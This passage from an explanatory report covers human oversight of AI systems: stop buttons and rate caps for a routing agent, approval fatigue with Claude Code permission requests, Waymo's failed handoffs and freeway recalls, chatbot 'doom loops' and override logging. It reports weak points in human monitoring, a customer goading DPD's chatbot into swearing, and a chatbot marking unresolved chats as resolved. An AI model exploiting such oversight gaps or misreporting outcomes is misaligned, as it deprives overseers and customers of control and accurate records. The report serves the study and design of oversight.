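| A cap of 5 changes a minute | 5 × 12 minutes | 60 |
| The cap and the alert | 5 × 6 minutes | 30 |

Most of the delay in stopping an agent comes before anyone presses the button, so making the button faster helps least. The EU's trading rules address the earlier delay by requiring alerts within five seconds of the triggering event. They also require someone independent of the trader to monitor the algorithm, which helps if the trader is reluctant to admit that the algorithm has gone wrong.

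Even with the cap, 60 changes are enough to send all 60 vans to the flooded bridge. The company could therefore add a limit on repetition, like the one in trading. For example, the agent could pause after sending 15 vans down a road it doesn't normally use, until the dispatcher confirms that the road is open. Then at most 15 vans would be at risk, however long she took to notice.

Caps also slow an agent down when it is right. If a motorway accident calls for 100 changes, the agent could make them in less than four minutes without the cap but would need 20 minutes with it. The company should look at how many changes the agent makes on ordinary days, set the cap somewhat above that number, and let the dispatcher lift it for a limited time.

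### Approving each action or watching

If a company tried to prevent all of these mistakes by having a person approve every action, the dispatcher would have two seconds for each at 30 changes a minute. Even with more time, people approve things without reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic tested what happens when one isn't.

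One study hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify making its check the default.

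The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests tire people out, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can cause harm.

The alternative is to let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users move towards this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

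Both figures can rise because approval and interruption are substitutes. Users who check every step can reject a bad one before it happens and seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in as it works. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, so some of the change may only reflect users learning where to change that setting.

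The increase in interruptions is weak evidence that users are watching for danger. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The study doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

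Agents can also stop on their own to ask a question, and on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. Asking would not have helped in the flood, because the routing agent's map gave it no reason to doubt that the bridge was open.

These findings are also hard to apply to other work. The coding data don't show, for example, whether a parcel company's dispatcher would notice a bad route in time. A programmer can test an agent's code and compare it with the old version before releasing it, but a dispatcher can't fully test a route without sending a van. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift from approving to watching may be slower or take a different form in such fields.

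For the routing agent, the dispatcher should probably approve the few actions that the company can't easily reverse, such as cancelling a delivery of medicine, and watch the rest with the help of alerts and caps. Each request for her approval should cover enough to be worth thinking about. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but a dispatcher can judge a plan to send 20 vans along the river road much better than 20 separate route changes.

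### The cost of stopping halfway

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can itself cause damage. Suppose the routing agent is moving 40 parcels from van 7 to van 12, and the dispatcher stops it after it has removed them from van 7's list but before it has added them to van 12's. Neither driver now has instructions to deliver them.

Programmers can prevent this by making the transfer a single unit that the system either completes or cancels entirely. Cancelling doesn't work once people have acted on the transfer. If the two drivers have already met in a car park and moved 15 of the parcels, restoring the old lists makes the records wrong, and someone has to ring the drivers to find out which parcels each one has.

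The company could therefore offer two kinds of stop. In an ordinary stop, the agent finishes the change it is making and doesn't start another. In an emergency stop, it halts at once, and staff sort out the unfinished work afterwards. The dispatcher should use the emergency stop whenever someone could get hurt, because lost parcels are much easier to put right than an injury or death.

EU trading firms face the same problem when they stop an algorithm partway through a strategy. They must be able to shut it down without creating disorderly trading conditions, and must have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. A parcel company likewise needs fixed routes ready and enough people to run them (see "Handing work from an AI system to a person").

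### Rehearsing the stop

A company can't know whether a stop works until someone uses it. The EU rules require trading firms to run yearly tests of their arrangements for shutdowns and other disruptions. They must also test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

Knight's first review of its controls, before the disaster, mainly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A rehearsal should start with a fault and test whether anyone stops it.

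On a quiet Sunday, the parcel company could put a false map into a test copy of the routing system and time how long the dispatcher on duty takes to notice, decide and halt the agent. She should know that there will be a test that month, but not when. An engineer then tries to change a route with each of the agent's cancelled credentials, including those of its helpers, and every attempt should fail. Finally, a few real vans drive the fixed routes for an hour, because those routes date from last year and may include a street that has since closed.

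The company should give the dispatcher a simple rule for when to stop the agent, such as two drivers reporting the same blocked road, and test whether she stops it without first looking for the cause. It should also test the weekend and night staff, because the engineer who built the stop will probably use it faster than anyone else. If a Sunday dispatcher needs 20 minutes instead of 12, the uncapped agent makes 600 changes, and even the capped one makes 100.

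## Handing work from an AI system to a person

In a handoff, the AI system's software usually determines when people take over, whereas a dispatcher who stops a routing agent chooses that moment. A company has to prepare for the possibility that the software will pass on hundreds of tasks at the busiest time, or fail to pass on one that needs a person.

### Six steps and their failures

The parcel company's handoff failed because the employee who took over the chat with the customer waiting for medicine couldn't redirect the van. Breaking a handoff into steps helps because each step fails differently and needs a different fix.

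| Step | How it fails | In the parcel company's chat |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects that it should hand over | It never does | The assistant keeps offering help articles about lost parcels |
| It asks for a person | The request reaches nobody | The request goes to a queue that nobody watches at night |
| The task waits | Help comes too late, or the wait itself does harm | The van takes the medicine back to the depot |
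| The system passes on the facts | Something is missing or wrong | The summary leaves out that the parcel contains medicine |
| The person takes control | She lacks the power or tools to act | The employee can see the van but can't redirect it |
| Both sides confirm who is in charge | Both act, or neither does | The assistant promises a refund while the employee sends a replacement |

To complete a handover, one pilot says "you have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". The parcel company could similarly keep the assistant responsible for a chat until an employee accepts it. The assistant would then stop replying, and the customer would see the employee's name.

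### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has remote staff who advise its cars when the software has low confidence in a decision. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city.

The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars stayed where they had stopped while they waited for answers, some of them in the middle of a junction.

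Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company told the newspaper that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stalled more than once, and some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times, but in a power cut hundreds of cars have the same problem at once.

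A second handoff also failed. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

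Waymo was also slow to stop its service. It let passengers finish trips already under way, and the electricity company's forecasts of when power would return were too optimistic. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks in its early days, when it had far fewer cars. Asking before crossing is cautious for a single car, but hundreds of cars doing it at once can block the streets. The worst failure was in the third step, because cars waited a long time in a dangerous place. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not. He also suspects that companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when they get too many, which could make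 delays grow faster than the shortage of staff alone would explain. Some stalled cars were blocking other Waymos, so staff needed to free them in the right order.

Waymo has since changed several of the steps. Its cars now get information about regional outages, and the company can instruct the whole fleet so that cars at traffic lights without power "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo has also trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for handling urgent problems first. It promised better staffing in major incidents, but wouldn't tell the hearing how many people it had added.

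The instruction to the fleet is probably the most useful change, because it prevents requests instead of speeding up the answers. But it only helps with problems that Waymo has foreseen. On 4 July 2026, dozens of stalled Waymos delayed traffic around the city's fireworks display, and more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area, KQED reported. This doesn't show that the earlier fix failed, because a crowd is a different problem from a power cut.

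### Waymo on closed freeways

During the power cut, Waymo's cars sent too many requests for help. On freeways, they drove into roadworks without detecting a problem, so programming them to request help when uncertain could not prevent the error.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

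Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software in June. The update was meant to recognise roadworks better and slow the car if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered one anyway. Remote assistance can help after a missed handoff, but by then the car is already among the workers and machinery.

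After the changes, at least eight similar incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, a day before the software update. If these are the three cars in the recall notice, one of the dates is wrong. The incident would show that the update had failed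 only if it happened afterwards. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places it in the week of the ban, which fits the later date better.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, though it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban will last until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo points out that nobody was hurt in the closures, and that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. The cars could still be dangerous to road workers, because most of those miles were nowhere near roadworks.

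On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Apparently the car went back to making its own decisions while the officer still believed he was in charge, which is a failure of the sixth step. Waymo had finished updating its cars to fix this fault by 6 November.

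The freeway cases show why a company can't rely on an AI system to detect every situation that needs a person. People must also be able to start the handoff themselves. A road worker who sees a car coming through the cones needs a phone number that somebody answers, and a parcel customer needs a button that reaches staff regardless of the assistant's confidence. The company can also set fixed triggers for a handoff, such as any mention of medicine or a second message saying that the answer didn't help.

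### Customers who can't reach a person

Failed handoffs are much more common in customer service than in emergencies, though the consequences are usually less serious. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD asked its chatbot about a missing parcel. The chatbot could not tell him where it was, pass him to a person or give him a phone number. He got the chatbot to swear and write a poem about how bad DPD was, and his posts about it spread widely. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

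Good figures on such failures are scarce, and many come from firms that sell customer service software. The research firm Gartner, which advises companies but does not sell chatbots, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023. Of these, 64% preferred that companies not use AI in customer service, and their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Customers reported that self-service, which includes help pages as well as chatbots, had fully resolved only 14% of their problems. AI assistants have improved a lot since then, so the share may well be higher now. The worry about reaching a person depends less on the technology, because a company can make it just as hard to get past a capable assistant.

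The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed banks' chatbots in 2023 and described customers stuck in "doom loops" of unhelpful answers with no way to reach staff. The review drew partly on complaints, which show how handoffs fail but don't measure how often they do.

Some companies have cut staff and then found that they still needed them. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before the workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them.

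Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person, though it kept the assistant.

Two companies are too few to show how often such cuts go wrong, and firms that regret them quietly won't make the news. But there is reason to expect the mistake, because an assistant takes the easy questions first and the ones left for staff take longer on average. A company that halves the number of calls reaching staff and then halves its staff will have too few people.

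### Laws on access to a person

Spain has one of the broadest laws on customers' access to a person. Law 10/2025, published in December 2025, gives customers a right to speak to a person on request and bars companies from relying only on automated answers. It covers large companies, along with providers of basic services such as energy, telecommunications and post. Companies must also answer 95% of phone requests to speak to a person within three minutes on average. They have until late December 2026 to comply.

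EU Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, is narrower. It lets a customer dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. These rules have applied since 19 June 2026. They cover help with a product, not the right to human intervention in a decision already made (see "Running an appeal route for customers").

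Customers in the United States have no general right to be transferred from an AI system to a person, though there have been proposals to let them do so. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and, on request, transfer them to a person in the United States. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in August 2024 that it would propose a rule letting bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not done so when the administration changed in January 2025.

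California has a stricter rule for driverless cars. A 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, required operators to set up a phone line by 1 July 2026 so that first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. During the power cut, one dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. The law also lets emergency services direct driverless cars to avoid an area, so the cars don't have to recognise an emergency by themselves.

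These laws mostly deal with the second and third steps of a handoff, asking for a person and waiting for one. A company could answer every call in 20 seconds with employees who can only read out the help page, so it still has to decide what its staff may do. The parcel company's staff should at least be allowed to pay a refund and redirect a van.

### A queue in a storm

How quickly customers reach a person depends mainly on how many chats the AI system hands over, how long each one takes, and how many employees are on duty. Suppose the parcel company's assistant hands over 10 chats a minute, and each takes an employee three minutes. That keeps 30 employees busy. The company has 36 on duty, who can take 12 chats a minute between them, so it seems to have a comfortable margin.

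A storm then triples demand to 30 chats a minute. The queue grows by 18 a minute, and after 20 minutes 360 customers are waiting. The last of them will wait 30 minutes (360 ÷ 12).

The queue lasts much longer than the storm. When demand returns to 10 chats a minute, staff can reduce the queue by only two chats a minute, so they need another three hours to clear it. Counting everyone who joins before it clears, 2,400 customers have to wait because of 20 busy minutes. Clearing the queue takes even longer if waiting customers also ring up or open a second chat.

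These waits would barely affect whether a company met Spain's target. If the service is open ten hours a day, it hands over about 180,000 chats in a 30-day month, and the 2,400 that waited are about 1.3% of them. A company could meet a 95% target every month and still fail its customers in every storm, so it should also measure its performance in its worst hour.

The company can shorten the queue in several ways. The table assumes that demand returns to normal after 20 minutes and nobody gives up.

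| What the company does | Longest wait | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| Brings in 18 more staff after ten minutes | 17 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Gives staff a summary that saves 30 seconds a chat | 22 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Answers the commonest question for everyone, which halves the storm's demand | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Takes urgent chats first | Almost none for urgent chats, 31 minutes for the rest | 3 hours |

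**Spare staff** are expensive if they sit idle. To avoid any queue in the storm, the company would need 90 people on duty instead of 36. It is much cheaper to train 18 people who normally do other jobs and can join within ten minutes. They help most with the recovery, because they raise spare capacity from two chats a minute to eight.

The easiest improvement is to answer a shared question once. If half the customers want to know whether the storm has delayed their parcel, the company can put the answer at the top of the chat and text it to everyone affected. This is like Waymo's instruction to its fleet. The answer has to be right, and somebody has to write it in the first few minutes.

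**Priority by risk** doesn't shorten the queue, but it makes non-urgent customers wait only about a minute longer. If 5% of the chats are urgent, that is 1.5 a minute during the storm, which 36 employees can easily take as they arrive. The software could put an urgent chat in the wrong group, so customers should be able to mark their own chats as urgent. Some will do so without good reason, but even if the urgent share rises to 20%, staff can still take those six chats a minute.

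A **safe state while waiting** makes a delay less harmful, though it doesn't shorten the queue either. For a car, it means stopping at the kerb. For the parcel company, it means the van keeps the medicine on board, no claim deadline passes, and the customer can leave a number for a call back. The company should do this whatever else it chooses, because every other remedy can fail in a large enough storm.

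A **limit on simultaneous automated work** is more useful for vehicles than for chats. Keeping a car out of a dark district prevents it from blocking a junction there, whereas accepting only as many chats as staff could support would turn away 360 customers during the storm, and they would have to come back later. If each car in the district needs a one-minute check every ten minutes, 30 free remote assistants can support at most 300 cars, and the company should keep the rest out. The parcel company can use the same calculation to limit how many vans its routing agent sends onto unfamiliar roads when a dispatcher must confirm each change.

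### Checking the summary

A written summary saves time only if it is right. A customer might write, "I don't care about the refund, I need the medicine today", and the AI assistant might summarise this as a refund request. An employee under pressure would pay the refund and close the chat quickly, which would look productive even though the customer still needed the medicine.

The best evidence on handing over information comes from hospitals. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied 10,740 patient admissions at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The hospitals trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23%. The study compared periods before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed.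 All the handoffs were also between people, but repeating the main points back should work at least as well when software hands over the work, since software can leave something out without indicating any uncertainty.

While the customer waits in the queue, the parcel company's assistant can show her the summary and ask her to correct it, since she knows the facts. The summary should have fixed fields for what she wants, what could go wrong if she has to wait, and what the assistant has already promised her. Each line links to the message it came from, and the employee opens the original conversation before refusing anything or closing an urgent case. Some customers will approve a summary without reading it, so a supervisor should also compare a few dozen summaries a month with the full conversations.

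## Recording overrides, stops and failed handoffs

After the flood, the depot manager rejected 21 of the 25 flags against drivers and confirmed four. If the parcel company kept only her clicks, its records would show that she disagreed with the flagging system 84% of the time, but not that her only mistakes were the four confirmations, or why she made them.

### What to put in the record

The table lists what a record of an override should contain, filled in for one driver whose suspension the manager prevented.

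| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event type and trigger | What happened, and why did a person look? | Override; a manager reviews every flag |
| Person and time | Who decided, and when? | Manager M07, Monday, 15.20 |
| System version | Which software and rules produced the output? | Flagging system 4.2, weekly limit of eight missed deliveries |
| Proposal | What would have happened otherwise? | Suspend driver D118 from Tuesday for nine missed deliveries |
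| What the person saw | What evidence did she have? | The flag and the delivery log; no road closures |
| Action | What did she do? | Rejected the suspension |
| Reason | Why? | "All nine addresses are across the river. Dispatch confirms the bridge is shut." |
| Time taken | Could she have checked properly? | Six minutes, after 70 minutes in the queue |
| Outcome | What happened to the driver? | Worked on Tuesday; flagged again that day for the same deliveries |
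| Later finding | Who was right? | The manager; a colleague from another depot checked the van's location on Thursday |

Software can fill in most of these fields, so the manager only has to add her reason and anything she checked elsewhere. If that takes 20 seconds per flag, 400 flags add just over two hours to her monthly work.

She should also do this when she confirms a flag. Otherwise the company would have records of her 21 good decisions after the flood but not of the four bad ones. The company also needs to count the outputs she accepted to calculate an *override rate*, the share of AI outputs shown to a person that the person rejects or changes.

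The record should include the system's version, which is easy to forget, and the reason for any human review. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists logs that don't identify the version as a separate kind of compliance gap, because nobody can later reproduce the result. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a log of why the software asked for a human review, such as a failed check or a particular rule. This lets a company distinguish bad outputs from cases that never needed a person.

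Recording only whether staff accepted an AI system's output can hide a lot of disagreement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined 108 tickets for which an AI system had drafted reports on computer security alerts. Analysts reused some or all of the draft in 91% of the tickets but agreed with the system's verdict in only 67%. In 34 tickets they deleted the action it had recommended, which a company would have missed if it counted reused drafts as acceptance.

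*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format that deals with this. Its override record keeps the original output, the exact changes and the reviewer's reason. It can also mark whether the reviewer only improved the wording of the system's decision or replaced the decision itself. If the depot manager rewrites an unclear suspension notice, the company needs better wording, but if she cancels the suspension, it may need a better rule.

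A record can also show which part of the system's reasoning a person rejected. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a design in which AI agents give arguments with sources for competing answers, and a reviewer can reject, change or add arguments before the system commits to an answer. In an invented example about a faulty air-conditioning unit, the agents favour a sensor fault, partly because a service bulletin mentions one. The reviewer rejects that argument because the bulletin doesn't cover the unit's serial number. She also adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor hadn't helped, and the system switches its answer to a loose damper linkage. The record keeps the rejected argument and her reason.

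The depot manager could use this to accept that nine deliveries failed but reject the claim that the driver was to blame. Akhtar and Freeman haven't measured whether their design improves decisions or how much work it adds, so the company should probably try it on disputed suspensions first.

The last field should read "not known" until a second person has checked the case. Shahid and colleagues warn that an override does not prove the system was wrong, because reviewers can be rushed or biased.

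For a stop, the company should record when someone first noticed the problem, when they decided to act, when the system halted, what kept running and who approved the restart. For a handoff, it should record what triggered the request, when an employee accepted it, what the summary contained and whether the employee could do what the customer needed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures of delegation, and proposes recording each transfer of authority and who owned the final decision. The customer waiting for medicine reached an employee who received the full conversation, so an ordinary log would show her handoff as a success.

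### What the law requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must identify the people who verified a result, but they don't have to include anyone's reasons. The article doesn't list any required fields for a system that flags drivers.

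Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, as *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) notes. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 26 gives deployers the same duty unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties take effect when the other postponed high-risk rules do. Six months is too short for a serious dispute. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam, for example, waited more than two years for a judgment on appeal. A company should keep the record of a disputed decision until the dispute is over, and delete routine records sooner.

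A technical standard may eventually specify what logs must contain. A draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). In its request for the standard, the Commission gave the drafters little guidance, telling them only to cover everything in Article 12.

A company can log a great deal and still know little about its reviewers. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging in about 32 hours of staff time. The log identified the organisation using the AI system but not the person overseeing it. Adding that person would require changing the company's login system, which might conflict with privacy.

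*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty without showing that anyone could oversee the system effectively. An entry such as "M07 confirmed, 15.41" shows that someone clicked, but not that she could have known about the bridge. A security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) requires more detail when an AI agent takes important actions on its own initiative, including the approver's identity, the time and the outcome. It doesn't mention the approver's reasons.

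Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, comes closer. The ICO wants organisations to record how a human reviewed a decision, as well as keep an audit trail of how the system reached it. The guidance doesn't list the fields to record, but a company could hardly describe a review without recording what the reviewer looked at.

The AI Act also has a duty to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest date depends on the incident:

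- 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it, in most cases
- 10 days if somebody has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The provider must also investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who want to correct a faulty map after an accident should therefore first save a copy of the map and software that were in use at the time.

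Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026 but may have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start. In September 2025, the Commission published a draft reporting template that a company could already use for its own incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### What hospitals learned from overridden alerts

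Hospital software has long warned doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and asked them for a reason when they override a warning. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. These rates could mean that the alerts are bad or that the clinicians are careless.

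Researchers have to read patients' records to find out whether an override was appropriate. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), a study of about 157,000 alerts. Doctors overrode 53% of the alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides in a sample appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates might have switched off both types of alert.

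Inappropriate overrides can also do more harm than appropriate ones. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 82% appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

The reasons doctors select are much less informative than these reviews. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Adam Wright and colleagues compared ten US sites, which offered doctors between 3 and 100 reasons. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. These reasons may often be true, but selecting them is also the fastest way for a busy doctor to carry on.

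Sarah Slight and colleagues (2013) checked one of these answers, "will monitor", in 121 appropriate overrides where a doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended. They found evidence of the monitoring in only 43. Some doctors may have monitored patients without writing it down, and the researchers had chosen doctors who overrode alerts unusually often. Even so, a hospital could not treat "will monitor" as a record that the monitoring had happened.

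Singh and colleagues suggest sorting overrides into five types. A clinician may have information the system lacks, disagree with the system based on the same information, lack time or staff, have to follow a local rule, or lack the skill to do what the system recommends. They expect few clinicians to report a lack of skill, so they would infer the type from several sources, including what the clinician did instead and how colleagues responded to similar cases. The framework comes from work on a single clinical platform, and they have not yet published a test of it.

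They also warn that even ten seconds of form-filling is too long for clinicians who handle dozens of recommendations an hour, and recommend one or two clicks instead. The depot manager handles far fewer cases, and each could cost a driver his pay, so she can write a sentence about each. The company should give her a short list of codes with none selected in advance, and compare some of her reasons with the evidence.

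### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report *disengagements*, which were occasions when the automated mode switched off because of a technical failure or the test driver had to take over for safety. The companies interpreted the rule differently, but they and journalists often used the annual figures to rank the technology.

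For 2018, Waymo reported 114 disengagements in about 1.27 million miles, or one every 11,000 miles. Apple reported 69,510 in about 80,000 miles. Apple's cars may well have been worse, but Apple had also counted far more kinds of takeover. In July 2018 it began counting only "important" disengagements and reported 28 in the next 56,000 miles. Its rate fell from about three a mile to one every 2,000 miles, and most of that improvement must have come from the new definition.

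The companies also drove in different places, and a car in the centre of San Francisco meets more difficult situations per mile than one on a quiet suburban road. A company could improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. The reports covered only testing, so they left out Waymo's commercial driverless service.

In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with reports of system failures that affect driving. It also proposed that companies report hard braking and cars that get stuck. US federal regulators have required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Crashes are easier to compare than takeovers because recording them depends less on a company's opinion of what might have happened, though a fair comparison still has to allow for where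 and how far the cars drove.

The parcel company would have the same trouble comparing depots. A depot beside a river will have more overrides in a wet month, and one manager may log a phone call to a driver as an override while another doesn't. The company should write down what counts as an override, give several managers the same ten events to log, and correct the definition wherever their logs differ.

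### What never reaches the log

Even a well-defined record leaves out people who avoid the system. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied hospitals where nurses were supposed to scan barcodes on patients' wristbands and medicines before giving a drug. They identified 15 kinds of *workaround*, an unofficial way to get a job done despite the system. Some nurses scanned copies of a patient's barcode stuck to a trolley or a doorframe, so the log recorded a successful identity check that nobody had made.

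The parcel company's drivers did something similar when they entered "delivery attempted" for addresses they couldn't reach. Overrides can also go unrecorded when a dispatcher tells a driver by phone to ignore the route, because the agent's log will still contain the original instruction. The company can find some of these cases by comparing planned routes with where the vans went. It should also spend time with drivers and dispatchers, who can explain why vans left the route.

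A *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but didn't, is harder to find because it may leave no trace. If a driver sees the water and turns round, the company learns about it only if she tells someone. A useful model is the confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 for pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. NASA removes names from the reports, and the US aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish people, except after accidents or crimes. The number of reports depends on how willing people are to send them, so it may rise because people trust the system more rather than because danger has increased.

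Customers who give up are the largest group a company is likely to miss. Queue software can count people who leave while waiting for an employee, but not those who never find the button to request one. A chat assistant may also mark a problem as resolved because the customer stopped replying. Suppose the parcel company's assistant closes 2,000 chats a day this way. The company contacts 200 of those customers at random and finds that 30 still need help. That suggests the handoff log is missing about 300 failed handoffs a day, plausibly from 200 to 400.

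### When the record becomes surveillance

A detailed record of overrides also tracks the people who make them. The company could use the "time taken" field to find managers who have too little time, or to rank all managers by speed. If the depot manager expects a ranking, she will hurry. If she expects her employer to use her written reasons against her, she will choose the safest code. The surveillance would harm her and make the records less accurate.

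*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. It recommends limits on what a company may use logs for, who can see them and how long it keeps them. A company should also be able to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

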